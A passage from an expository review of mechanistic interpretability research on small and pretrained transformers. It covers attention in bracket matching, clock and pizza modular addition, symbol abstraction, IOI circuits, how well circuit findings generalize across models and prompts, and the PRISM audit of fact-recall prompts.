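v + β(u_open + u_close)

where v comes from the rest of the string, and the two u's are the contributions of "{" and "}". If these don't cancel out, the second term eventually swamps the first. With invented numbers, let an unmatched "(" contribute (0, 1), an unmatched "[" contribute (0, −1), and each completed pair leave a remainder of (0.1, 0). After 10 pairs, the rescaled sums are (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), which are easy to tell apart. After 1,000 pairs, they are (1.00, 0.01) and (1.00, −0.01), so the MLP can hardly tell a string that needs ")" from one that needs "]". A model that is right for strings of every length must therefore have u_open + u_close = 0.

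Wen and colleagues call this the balance condition. They also show that a model satisfying it can solve the task if its MLP is powerful enough. When string length is limited, a nearly perfect model only has to satisfy the condition approximately.

The condition barely constrains where the model attends. It requires that the gap between the attention scores of an opening bracket and its partner stay the same, whichever closing bracket attends to them. A head that attends equally to every position satisfies this, because the gap is always zero. Its attention pattern contains no information about brackets, yet models that Wen and colleagues trained with uniform attention were over 99% accurate.

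Ordinary training could still favor the stack. To check, the researchers trained small transformers with one attention head per layer on strings with two types of bracket, nested up to four deep. All the models predicted at least 97% of closing brackets correctly, but most had no stack-like attention pattern. They then compared models trained from 40 random starting points, using the squared difference between their attention patterns on one string. The average difference was 2.20, not far below the 2.85 for patterns generated at random. It fell to 0.24 when the researchers fixed the first layer to a simple form that the proof allows, so much of the variation seems to depend on what the first layer learns.

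This is good evidence against inferring a mechanism from an attention pattern alone. Most circuit studies also use patching or ablation, and Wen and colleagues say their results don't contradict such work.

But interventions don't guarantee a single answer either. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines networks that compute simple logical functions and are small enough to check every candidate explanation. Several circuits could reproduce a network's behavior, and several algorithms could pass the causal tests. These networks had no attention layers, and stricter tests might rule out some of the rival explanations.

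### Clock and pizza

Nanda and colleagues found that a transformer trained on modular addition adds angles on a circle. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls this the clock algorithm and describes another, called pizza because it works inside the circle instead of on its edge.

On a 12-hour clock face, 1 + 3, 12 + 4 and 10 + 6 all give 4. If we draw a straight line between the two numbers in each sum, all three midpoints lie on the line from 2 to 8. For sums that give 5, the midpoints lie on a line from halfway between 2 and 3 to halfway between 8 and 9. A model can therefore add two numbers by averaging their vectors and finding which line the average is closest to.

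The average of the vectors for a and b points in the direction w(a + b)/2, or directly opposite, where w is the angle between consecutive numbers. The model needs the full angle, w(a + b), and can get it from the approximation

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t

The absolute values also remove the difference between the two ends of the line. An MLP layer can compute absolute values easily, whereas the clock algorithm has to multiply the coordinates of the two inputs, which attention makes possible. The two algorithms give a candidate answer c these scores:

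Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the pizza score shrinks to zero as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle. For example, the midpoint for 11 + 5 is the center of the clock face, which lies on every line and so doesn't identify the answer. A pizza model therefore needs several circles, with the numbers in different orders, so that numbers on opposite sides of one circle are closer together on another. One model that did addition modulo 59 had 32.8% accuracy with a single circle and 91.4% with three.

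Researchers can use the same factor to tell the algorithms apart. Zhong and colleagues compared a transformer whose attention was fixed to be uniform with one that had ordinary attention. When they kept one circle at a time in the uniform model, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its logits and the clock formula about 75%. Its accuracy also dropped to zero for certain differences between a and b. The ordinary transformer's accuracy did not depend on the difference, as the clock formula predicts. Ablating frequencies, as Nanda and colleagues did, would not separate the two algorithms, because both use them.

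Zhong and colleagues then trained models with a mixture of uniform and ordinary attention. Models with mostly uniform attention learned the pizza algorithm and those with mostly ordinary attention learned the clock algorithm, with a sharp transition between them. Wider models needed a larger share of ordinary attention before they learned clock. Most models did not clearly learn either algorithm. Only 34% of one-layer models, and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers, arranged the numbers in circles closely enough to meet the researchers' strict cutoff, and the researchers left the rest largely unexplained.

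Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that clock and pizza are different algorithms. They took a trained model of each kind that Zhong and colleagues had published and grouped the MLP neurons by frequency. If a clock model had added the angles by this stage, the inputs to a group of neurons should form a circle. In both models, the inputs formed a filled disc, which is what adding the two vectors produces. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock algorithm is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice.

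*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* makes a similar but more abstract argument. It interprets both models as approximating the Chinese remainder theorem, a method for recovering a number from its remainders under several divisors. These replies weaken the claim that small design changes produce entirely different algorithms. But a shared early stage does not explain why one model failed on certain differences between a and b and the other did not. Whether the models use the same algorithm depends on how detailed the description is, and predicting their errors would require the details that differ.

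### How the training data changes the solution

Li and Webb mainly varied the training data, whereas the clock and pizza experiments changed the architecture and kept the data the same. They trained transformers with GPT-2 small's architecture from scratch on ABA and ABB patterns. Each sequence contained only one complete example, as in "ga ti ga lo mu", which should continue with "lo". The model has to infer the rule from the first three tokens and apply it to the last two.

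The transformers developed symbol abstraction heads that infer the rule, but they applied the rule with a rotation instead of the other two kinds of head that Yang and colleagues found. At the last position, the model keeps "lo" and "mu" in separate parts of the vector according to their roles. Later layers always read the answer from the same part, which already holds the right token under one of the rules. Under the other rule, the model rotates the vector to move the right token there.

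Li and Webb tested this with a classifier trained on prompts that followed one rule. Under a single rule, the right answer always has the same role, so the classifier could have learned to detect either the role or the answer. On prompts that followed the other rule, which separate the two, the classifier always tracked the role in the first five layers and the answer from layer 7 onwards (counting from 0).

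Their main experiment measured whether a model represented the rule independently of the tokens. They recorded the average activation at the third token over 1,000 ABA prompts and 1,000 ABB prompts made from the same tokens. On new prompts, they then swapped one rule for the other in every layer at once:

new activation = old activation − average for ABA + average for ABB

The swap has worked if the model now continues "ga ti ga lo mu" with "mu". The flip rate is the share of prompts on which the swap works. A model that has learned a separate response for each token should have a low flip rate, because the same adjustment would be unlikely to work for all of them.

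| What varied | Less diverse | Flip rate | More diverse | Flip rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of training prompts | 200 | Near 0% | 100,000 | 100% |
| Vocabulary size | 50 tokens | 0% | 500 tokens | Close to 100% |
| Number of rules | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |
| Share of tokens tied to one role | 100% | Near 0% | 0% | 98% |

The effect of the number of prompts is the least surprising, because models trained on very few prompts could not solve new ones. The comparison of rules used 100 tokens, and the ten rules had longer patterns such as ABCBA, so the number of rules was not the only difference.

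The effect of tying tokens to roles, which Li and Webb call role-token bias, is better evidence for the sceptics. With full bias, half the tokens appeared only in role A during training and the other half only in role B, so the identity of the third token revealed the rule. These models remained almost perfectly accurate on prompts like those in their training data, so a researcher who measured only accuracy would not have noticed that the flip rate had fallen from 98% to near zero.

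The difference appeared when Li and Webb reversed the tokens' roles at test time. Models trained with full bias and a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed this test, while models with much larger vocabularies passed it at every level of bias. Li and Webb don't clearly state the vocabulary size for the 98% figure, so it is hard to know whether the flip rate would fall as far with a large vocabulary. They found a smaller drop, from 100% to 44%, in a second task, which used a vocabulary of about 20,000 tokens and required models to complete prompts like "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" with "tall".

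Architecture mattered much less. Three transformers with modified attention or weight sharing had flip rates of about 90% or more. A network made only of MLP layers, which receives the whole prompt at once, reached 100% in all five runs with a vocabulary of 10,000, though it took about 40,000 training steps to master the task, twice as many as the transformer. This network has no attention and so can't contain symbol abstraction heads, which means that a high flip rate shows that a network represents the rule but doesn't show how it computes it. The test was less specific here, because the network has no separate token positions and Li and Webb had to adjust its entire hidden vector.

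Researchers who study symbol tasks can reply that more diverse training data favored symbolic solutions in the same experiments, and that ordinary text is far more diverse than these training sets. They can also reply that longer training had a similar effect. Li and Webb usually measured the flip rate when a model first reached 95% accuracy. With a vocabulary of 50, the flip rate was 0% at that point but rose sharply about 6.5 times as far into training.

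It is unclear how far these replies apply to pretrained models. Ordinary text is diverse, but its words are not interchangeable. Judges sentence defendants far more often than the reverse, so a model can often guess who did what from the nouns alone, much as the biased models could infer the rule from the token. Results also varied with model size. A tiny two-layer transformer had a flip rate of 96% as soon as it mastered the 50-token task, while the 12-layer model's was still zero at that point. Li and Webb suggest that the tiny model lacked the capacity for the statistical shortcut. If so, experiments on very small models may exaggerate how readily larger ones learn the rule.

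### Indirect object identification with two heads

The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small has 26 attention heads. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained a single-layer model with no MLP that needs only two heads for the task.

Adhikari reduced each sentence to three names, with a marker at the start and another where the answer should follow. "John Mary Mary" should continue with "John", and "John Mary John" with "Mary". A model with one attention head gave each name a probability of about 50%, while a model with two heads and the same number of parameters was always right.

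The two heads have different jobs. One attends to the first two names and raises the scores of both. The other attends to the repeated name and to the name that occurs only once, and mostly writes the difference between the right and the wrong name. Adding the outputs cancels the wrong name:

(right + wrong) + (right − wrong) = 2 × right

The cancellation is only approximate in the trained model. GPT-2 small reaches the answer in several steps, and it has to find the names among other words in sentences with different structures. Adhikari's model doesn't have to find the names this way. When Adhikari retrained it without information about token positions, its accuracy fell to about 70%, so it depends partly on the names always occurring in the same places.

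Sceptics can reasonably object that the stripped-down task left out whatever the other heads are for. The evidence for the small circuit is also limited. There are only 60 possible sequences and every training batch contained all of them, so perfect accuracy doesn't show that the model could handle a new sequence. Architecture again affected the result. A model with two layers and one head per layer learned a different circuit, in which the second layer used the first layer's output to determine where to attend and what to copy.

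Adhikari considers the simplicity an advantage. If two heads are enough for the logic of the task, the extra heads in GPT-2 small may reflect the many other things it learned to do. Researchers could test this by gradually adding longer sentences or extra clauses to see when two heads stop being enough. Until someone answers that question, which Adhikari leaves open, the two-head circuit shows what can solve the simplified task but doesn't explain how GPT-2 small solves the original.

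### What would justify extending a finding

If architecture, training data and random starting weights can all change a mechanism, researchers need a reason to expect a finding from one model to hold in another. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, compares this to sampling in psychology, where researchers study some people to learn about people in general. Interpretability researchers also study samples, but they rarely specify which models the samples represent. It is also unclear what "the same circuit" means in two models, since the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Trott proposes five ways in which components of different models could correspond:

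- **Function:** they do the same job.
- **Development:** they appear at a similar point in training.
- **Position:** they occur in similar layers.
- **Relations:** they interact with other components in similar ways, as induction heads do with previous-token heads.
- **Configuration:** they occupy similar regions in the space of weights or activations.

He regards function as the minimum requirement and the others as further evidence that two circuits are alike. Researchers could then state precisely what should carry over. For example, they might predict that every model in a family develops a certain kind of head early in training, without predicting which layer it will appear in.

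Trott examined the development and position of previous-token heads in Pythia, a family of models whose developers released several training runs that differ only in their random seed. He used nine runs at each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. At 16 points in training, he measured how much attention each head gave to the preceding token in sentences from English stories.

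Strong previous-token attention emerged after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens, in models of every size. In larger models, it began slightly earlier, grew faster and reached a higher peak. The growth curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between runs of the same size and 0.95 between runs of different sizes. The position of the heads varied more than their timing. In the smallest model, for example, they tended to form in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) reports similar timing for heads that may help models interpret ambiguous words, based mainly on two Pythia models with 14 million and 410 million parameters.

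Attention patterns vary more between training runs when researchers look at all the heads. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, repeatedly trained small transformers and matched each head with the most similar one in the same layer of another run. In an eight-layer model, the average similarity fell from 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5, then rose again in the last layers. The residual stream was more stable than the heads, and weight decay made the heads more consistent. In deeper layers, the less stable heads tended to be more important to how the model worked, so a circuit study could easily pick out heads that another training run would not reproduce.

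Both studies compared where heads attend, and the bracket experiments show that this can reveal little about what a model computes. Trott acknowledges that he didn't test whether the heads he studied did the same job in each model. He chose previous-token heads because they are simple and useful enough that most models should learn them, so their consistency doesn't show that complicated circuits would be equally consistent. He hopes researchers will eventually be able to use properties such as size and training data to predict which models share a mechanism. To test such predictions, they would need many models trained under controlled conditions, but most developers don't release repeated training runs or intermediate checkpoints.

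## Whether one task is solved by one mechanism

Within a single trained model, different prompts for the same task may trigger different mechanisms. Researchers studying indirect object identification (IOI) typically score the model's components on hundreds of sentences and average the scores. The average describes a single mechanism only if the model processes all those sentences in the same way. If it processes some of them differently, the circuit identified from the averages will contain parts of more than one mechanism, and the usual procedure will not reveal this.

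### A circuit made of two mechanisms

Rai and colleagues tested this by deliberately mixing two tasks. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 600 prompts, half of them additions and half entity-binding prompts about objects in boxes, and took the 5% of connections with the highest average scores as the circuit. They compared this circuit with circuits of the same size found on each task alone.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
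| --- | --- | --- |
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither single-task circuit explains the other task, so the model seems to use different mechanisms for the two. But the mixed circuit does at least as well on each task as that task's own circuit, so someone who believed that all 600 prompts belonged to one task would not have noticed a problem.

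Of the connections in the mixed circuit, 28% are also in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. The mixed circuit is mostly a combination of the other two. All three circuits are the same size, so the mixed circuit contains only 43% of the addition circuit's connections, yet it is just as faithful on addition. Evidently, 5% of the model's connections are enough for both mechanisms.

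A small example with invented scores shows how averaging produces this result.

| Connection | Importance for addition | Importance for entity binding | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Q | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| R | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If the researcher keeps the top two connections, the circuit contains P and Q and works on both tasks, because every prompt has the connection it needs most. Faithfulness falls when a circuit leaves out something the prompts need, but not when it includes harmless connections that some prompts never use. The researcher therefore can't tell from a high score whether one mechanism handles every prompt or two mechanisms handle half each.

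Averaging can also hide a mechanism completely. If only a tenth of the prompts were additions, P's average would drop to 1 and R would take its place. The circuit could still score well overall while failing on the additions.

### Variants of the same task

Addition and entity binding are obviously different tasks, so Rai and colleagues also looked for differences within tasks. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the complexity, the syntax or the kind of item. IOI sentences, for example, could have three people instead of two, or "Person X" and "Person Y" instead of names. They found a circuit on each variant and tested it on comparable variants of the same task. They counted a transfer as failed if the transferred circuit was less faithful than the variant's own circuit by more than chance differences between test prompts would explain.

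| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All 136 pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The pairs come from GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Since 101 of the 136 pairs involve entity binding, the totals mostly reflect that task. In Qwen, a circuit found on questions about the first of eight boxes had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

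The seven pairs in the last column are the best evidence for different mechanisms. One-way transfer is harder to interpret because the mechanism for a harder variant may include everything an easier one needs. In Llama, for instance, a circuit for sums of three numbers also worked on sums of two, but a circuit for two did not work on three. The overlap between circuits is also inconclusive. Rai and colleagues measured it by dividing the number of connections two circuits share by the number that appear in either. The median was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way, and 0.45 for pairs that did not transfer.

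To fix this, they sort the prompts before averaging. They score the connections on each prompt separately, cluster prompts with similar scores, and find a circuit for each cluster. On mixtures of different tasks, the algorithm never put prompts from two tasks in the same cluster. It also largely separated the variants in the seven pairs where neither circuit transferred.

The circuits for those groups were less clear. In four of the seven pairs, different circuits clearly covered different variants, while random groups showed a boundary in two. For the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping. When clustering within a task, Rai and colleagues also told the algorithm how many groups to make, which a researcher looking for unknown mechanisms could not do. They therefore treat the groups as hypotheses about where mechanisms differ.

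### Different signals for the same head

Another option is to find a separate circuit for every prompt, as Franco, Rohr and colleagues did for IOI in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026). They start with the heads that directly affect the answer and trace why each one attended where it did. A head's attention depends on how well the vectors at two positions match along certain directions, which the researchers calculate from the head's weights. They measure how much each earlier component wrote along each direction, then remove the largest contributions one by one until the head's attention falls below a threshold. The removed contributions are the signals that caused the attention. They then repeat the process for the heads that sent those signals. The method needs only one run of the model and no contrast prompt.

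In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups according to whether the right name came first or second, and wording made little difference. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, the circuits formed many smaller groups that matched the wording of the template. Researchers therefore can't assume that they should control for the same variation in both models.

The main difference in GPT-2 involves one of the name movers, head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9, both counted from 0). It copies the right name to the output in both kinds of sentence, but very different signals guide it. If the right name comes second, four earlier heads mark it as the second item in a pair. If it comes first, that label would pick out the wrong person, and head 9.9 relies on more general signals about repetition and parallel structure.

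These descriptions are less certain than the groups. A language model wrote them from texts in which each signal was strong, and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 received a description that passed a statistical test. Franco and colleagues call the interpretations suggestive. The circuits are also incomplete, because the method does not trace what caused an MLP layer to send a signal.

The researchers found a similar pattern when they translated the task into Spanish, French and Portuguese. The multilingual model mGPT used many of the same components in all four languages, but some of the signals differed. Its circuits grouped first by name order and then by language. More closely related languages tended to have more similar circuits, though four languages give only six pairs to compare.

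### When both names occur twice

GPT-2's circuit for IOI was thought to find the name that occurs twice and output the other one. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested it in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* on sentences where this method should fail because the correct name also occurs more than once. They added a short statement such as "Mary was happy" before John gives something away, and a second statement to mention Mary a third time. The table gives the average logit difference in favor of the correct name.

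| Mentions of the right name | Full model | Original circuit | New circuit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| 2 | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| 3 | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The full model performed worse on the new sentences, as Wang and colleagues had already seen with similar ones. The original circuit's performance barely dropped, and with three mentions its logit difference was 2.6 times the model's. Taken at face value, these results mean that the circuit solved a problem its own algorithm could not.

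This happens because researchers test a circuit by ablating every path outside it, including paths from particular words to particular heads. In the original sentences, the heads that detect repetition get useful information only from the second "John", so the circuit includes only that path. The new sentences also repeat "Mary", but the test ablates the path that would carry this information. The circuit therefore detects that "John" is repeated but not that "Mary" is, and it reliably predicts "Mary". In the full model, by contrast, one of the S-inhibition heads divides its attention about equally between the two repeated names.

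Nainani and colleagues then searched for new circuits with the original method, path patching. They found the same 26 heads, with 10 more connections for the second "Mary" and another 10 for the third. The new circuits reached a little over three quarters of the model's logit difference. Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit generalizes surprisingly well. That is fair for the heads, but the procedure the circuit supposedly carries out does not generalize, because discarding every repeated name would leave no answer.

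They only partly explain how the model chooses between two repeated names. Both the model and the new circuit did better when the right name came first, and one previous-token head attended much more to whichever name came first. This fits Franco and colleagues' finding that GPT-2's circuits depend on name order.

### Several mechanisms on the same prompt

Sorting prompts into groups can separate mechanisms only if each prompt uses one of them. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that models combine three when they retrieve an item from a list. They used pairs of prompts like these:

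- **Original:** Ana likes figs, Ben likes kale, Cy likes rice, Dot likes soup. What does Dot like?
- **Contrast:** Ben likes figs, Ana likes rice, Cy likes kale, Dot likes soup. What does Ana like?

The researchers took the vector at the last position of the contrast prompt, just before the model retrieves the answer, and patched it into the original prompt. The model's new answer shows what kind of information the vector carried.

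| Mechanism | What the vector carries | Answer after patching |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Positional | "The second pair" | kale |
| Lexical | "The pair with Ana" | figs |
| Reflexive | "The item rice" | rice |

If the patch has no effect, the model still answers "soup".

Another possible explanation for the third result is that the vector already contained the finished answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore repeated the test with an answer that did not appear in the original prompt. The model did not produce that answer, but it did when they patched the next layer instead, where retrieval had already taken place. The earlier vector must have contained a pointer to a word in the prompt, which could not work when the word was missing.

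The strongest evidence for the positional mechanism, which earlier studies had favored, came from lists of only two or three groups. In lists of 20 groups, position determined the answer near the beginning and end but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. Most other answers there matched the lexical or reflexive mechanism, or came from a group close to the one that position indicated. The mix of mechanisms also depended on which item the question asked for. For "Who likes soup?", models relied on the reflexive mechanism instead of the lexical one, which can't help because attention reaches only backwards, so the vector at "Dot" contains nothing about soup.

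Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three in a formula for the score of each group i:

score of i = w_pos · N(i; p, σ²) + w_lex · [i = l] + w_ref · [i = r]

Here p, l and r are the groups that the three mechanisms point to, and the w's are weights learned from the model's behavior. N is a bell curve centered on p. It is wider when p is in the middle of the list, where position is less precise. Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise, so the mechanisms that point to l and r each affect only one group.

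On one task in Gemma-2 2B, the formula's predictions had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's own probabilities, where 1 is a perfect match. Predictions based on position alone scored 0.44, worse than the 0.50 for giving every group the same probability. The formula predicts averages over 150 patched prompts and is less informative about any single prompt. The pattern of mixing appeared in all nine models the researchers tested, from 2 to 72 billion parameters, so it is unlikely to be peculiar to one network.

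These results do not fully explain what Rai and colleagues found. If models rely on position at both ends of a list, the circuits for the first and last box should resemble each other, but in Qwen they were the least similar of all. The mismatch may arise because the two studies used lists of different lengths, or because the same kind of mechanism uses different components at each end.

### What different tasks and prompts share

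Other researchers have found that a model can use the same components for tasks that look unrelated. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared IOI with the Colored Objects task in GPT-2 Medium. A Colored Objects prompt has one worked example, followed by a list of three objects (such as a green cup, a red book and a black pen) and a question about the color of one of them. Both tasks require the model to choose one of several words in the prompt and copy it.

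Of the 32 most important attention heads, 25 (78%) were the same in IOI and Colored Objects. Many of the same heads detected the repeated word and copied the answer, but the step in between differed. In IOI, inhibition heads made the copying heads ignore one of the names, while in Colored Objects another group of heads directed them to the right object. The inhibition heads were active in Colored Objects too, but they spread their attention over all the colors and didn't help.

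GPT-2 Medium got only 49.6% of the Colored Objects prompts right, although it always named one of the three colors. Merullo and colleagues forced four heads to attend to the two wrong colors: the three inhibition heads and a head that lowers the score of whatever it attends to. Accuracy rose to 93.7%. Much of that gain is unsurprising, since the researchers used their knowledge of which answers were wrong. But the intervention also made the copying heads attend less to the wrong colors, as expected from the IOI circuit. This is better evidence than the accuracy gain, and it suggests that this part of the circuit works the same way in both tasks.

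Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, looked for mechanisms shared between two ways of prompting for the same task. An instruction prompt might say "The capital city of Japan is", while an example prompt gives pairs such as "Korea: Seoul" and ends with "Japan:". In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, some attention heads, which they call lexical task heads, write vectors that describe the task. When they converted one such head's output into token scores, the top tokens for both prompts were variants of "cities". Across 17 tasks, an average of 73% of a task's lexical task heads appeared with both kinds of prompt.

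The criterion was lenient. A head qualified if, in as few as 10% of the prompts, at least one of its ten highest-scoring tokens was on a list of words describing the task. Yang and colleagues therefore also tested whether the heads have the same effect with both kinds of prompt. They averaged the heads' outputs over instruction prompts or example prompts, amplified them and patched them into a prompt that contained only "Japan:". Outputs from instructions and from examples improved accuracy by similar amounts, while outputs from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not improve it. The effect ranged from about 10% to 90% of the model's performance, depending on the task.

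They use this sharing to explain why accuracy depends so much on a prompt's phrasing. Prompts that failed tended to activate the lexical task heads more weakly, and strengthening those heads corrected some of the failures. So a difference in behavior doesn't require a different mechanism. But the model also represents tasks with function vectors, and earlier researchers had found that mostly different heads produce these vectors depending on whether the prompt gives instructions or examples.

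### Whether the studies measure the same thing

Much of the disagreement comes from researchers using different criteria for whether mechanisms are the same. Merullo and colleagues count heads, which places head 9.9 in GPT-2 in a single mechanism for IOI, while Franco and colleagues compare signals and find that the same head takes part in two. Similarly, one of the lexical task heads promotes words for cities when the task is to name a capital and words for companies when the task is to name a product's maker. Reusing a head can mean reusing only a general operation, such as copying, while the information that controls it changes.

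The percentage of shared heads also needs a baseline, because unrelated tasks may share many components too. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) examined six tasks in five models. For each prompt, they selected the most important 10% of components and defined the task's circuit as the components selected for at least half of its prompts. For each task, they then ablated either its own circuit or another task's circuit. The results below are for one method of scoring importance.

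| Parts counted | Median share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | Extra accuracy lost when ablating the task's own circuit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention heads and MLP layers | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Individual MLP neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

A model can seem to have one mechanism for every task or a different one for nearly every prompt, depending on whether its circuits are described in terms of heads and layers or individual neurons. At the level of heads and layers, a task seems to have one stable mechanism, but ablating another task's circuit hurts performance almost as much as ablating the task's own. Neuron-level circuits are specific to their task, but few of the same neurons appear from prompt to prompt.

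Li and Subramani argue that tasks can share components without sharing an algorithm, and they cite the 78% overlap as a case where researchers inferred a shared algorithm. The criticism applies only partly, because 14 of the 17 components shared by all six tasks in the model Li and Subramani examined most closely were MLP layers, whereas Merullo and colleagues counted only attention heads. Merullo and colleagues also point out that another known circuit, which completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year, shares essentially no heads with the IOI circuit. Their experiment on the inhibition heads supports a shared mechanism more directly than the 78% overlap does.

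Low overlap between circuits is just as ambiguous. Li and Subramani used two scoring methods, and the circuits the two methods found for the same task overlapped by only 0.23, while circuits for different tasks found with a single method overlapped by 0.56. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports two subgraphs that both solve IOI perfectly but overlap by only 4.1%. If a model contains several subgraphs that can each solve the task, two searches may return different ones even when the model processes every prompt the same way.

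Experiments in which competing mechanisms would produce different answers avoid most of these problems. Gur-Arieh and colleagues could tell from a one-word answer whether a patched vector carried a position, a name or a pointer, without having to decide how much two circuits must overlap to count as the same. But researchers must think of the possible mechanisms before they can design such a test, and for most tasks nobody has listed them.

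## Whether a correct answer shows that a fact was recalled

A model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" may have learned where the children's author was born, or it may have inferred the country from her Swedish-sounding name. A researcher can't tell which from the answer alone. Yet the main studies of fact recall selected prompts that the model answered correctly, then treated every correct answer as a recalled fact.

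Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, examined the effect of separating these cases. Their method, PRISM, builds a set of prompts for each of four scenarios. Each model needs its own sets, because models differ in which facts they have learned and which shortcuts they use. The examples below are for GPT-2 XL.

| Scenario | What the model does | Prompt | Prediction |
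| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generic text | Continues a sentence without supplying a fact | Nara also enjoyed success in | the |
| Guesswork | Gives an answer of the right kind without settling on it | Sonar Kollektiv originated in | Russia |
| Heuristic | Infers an answer from a surface cue | Hirashima Hideyoshi, who has a citizenship of | Japan |
| Exact recall | Retrieves a fact learned in training | Shibuya-kei, that was created in | Japan |

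Sonar Kollektiv is a real record label from Berlin, so the guess is wrong. The model has no fact to recall about Hirashima Hideyoshi, because he doesn't exist. Shibuya-kei is a style of Japanese pop music.

### Three tests for a prediction

PRISM separates the scenarios with three tests:

1. **Is the model completing a fact?** The prompt must name a subject and a relation, and the prediction must be of the right type, such as a place for a birthplace. Predictions like "the" don't count.
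2. **Is the prediction confident?** The researchers put the same question in at least five wordings, such as "was born in" and "is originally from". A prediction is confident if it is among the model's three most probable tokens for at least five wordings. If it appears for only one, it is a guess.
3. **Could the model have used a heuristic?** The researchers check for three surface cues and estimate whether the model has memorized the fact.

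The first cue is overlap between the subject and the answer, as when a model says that the invented town of Limanaga is the capital of "Lim". The second is the form of a person's name. For Lindgren, the researchers would give the model "Astrid Lindgren is a common name in the following country:" and check whether "Sweden" is among its ten most probable tokens. The third is the wording of the prompt. If "She was born in" alone puts the answer in the top ten, the model may not need the subject.

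Saynova and colleagues estimated memorization from Wikipedia page views, because earlier research had found that models are more likely to have memorized facts about popular subjects. They counted an answer as exact recall only if the subject was popular, the answer was confident and correct, and none of the three cues was present. For heuristics, they used only subjects from an online name generator, which guaranteed that the model had not memorized anything about them.

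These strict rules produce clear examples of each scenario but leave out many ordinary prompts. Lindgren would probably fit neither group. She is famous enough for a model to have learned facts about her, but PRISM's rules exclude her from exact recall if her name suggests Sweden, and from heuristics because she is real. For GPT-2 XL, only 191 facts, appearing in 1,322 prompts, qualified as exact recall.

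The checks also miss some cues. In 1,771 cases, GPT-2 XL made a confident prediction about an invented subject although none of the checks had found a cue. For example, it associated "Nina Schopenhauer" with philosophy, presumably because of Arthur Schopenhauer. The exact-recall group may include similar cases. One published example from that group is "Thomas Ong is a citizen of", completed with "Singapore", where Ong is a common surname.

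### The prompts behind earlier work

Saynova and colleagues also audited the 1,209 prompts on which Meng and colleagues based their account of where models store facts. GPT-2 XL completes all of these prompts correctly. They come from a collection called CounterFact, which Geva and colleagues also used. The table covers the 1,181 prompts with a popularity score.

| Popularity of the subject | Possible heuristic | No heuristic found | Total |
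| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Above 1,000 | 338 | 478 | 816 |
| 1,000 or below | 172 | 193 | 365 |
| Total | 510 | 671 | 1,181 |

Of the 510 prompts with a possible heuristic, 335 had wording that suggested the answer, 155 had a name that suggested it, and 20 had both. Saynova and colleagues think the model likely relied on heuristics for these prompts, but acknowledge that the checks can only show that a heuristic was available. The 338 prompts about popular subjects are the most ambiguous, because the model could have recalled the fact, used the cue or done both.

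That leaves 478 prompts, about 40% of the original set, as plausible cases of exact recall. Some of these may still be lucky guesses. CounterFact has only one wording per fact, so the researchers could not test whether the model was confident.

Adding noise to the subject, the first step of causal tracing, gave further evidence of shortcuts. If a model recalls a fact about a subject, hiding the subject should make the answer less probable. For 22 of the CounterFact prompts, the noise made the answer more probable, and the wording check had flagged 18 of these. For example, prompts ending in "is affiliated with the religion of" always had the answer "Islam". For another 37 prompts, the noise lowered the probability by less than 40%. One had the form "[person] professionally plays the sport of ice", which almost anyone would continue with "hockey" without knowing the player.

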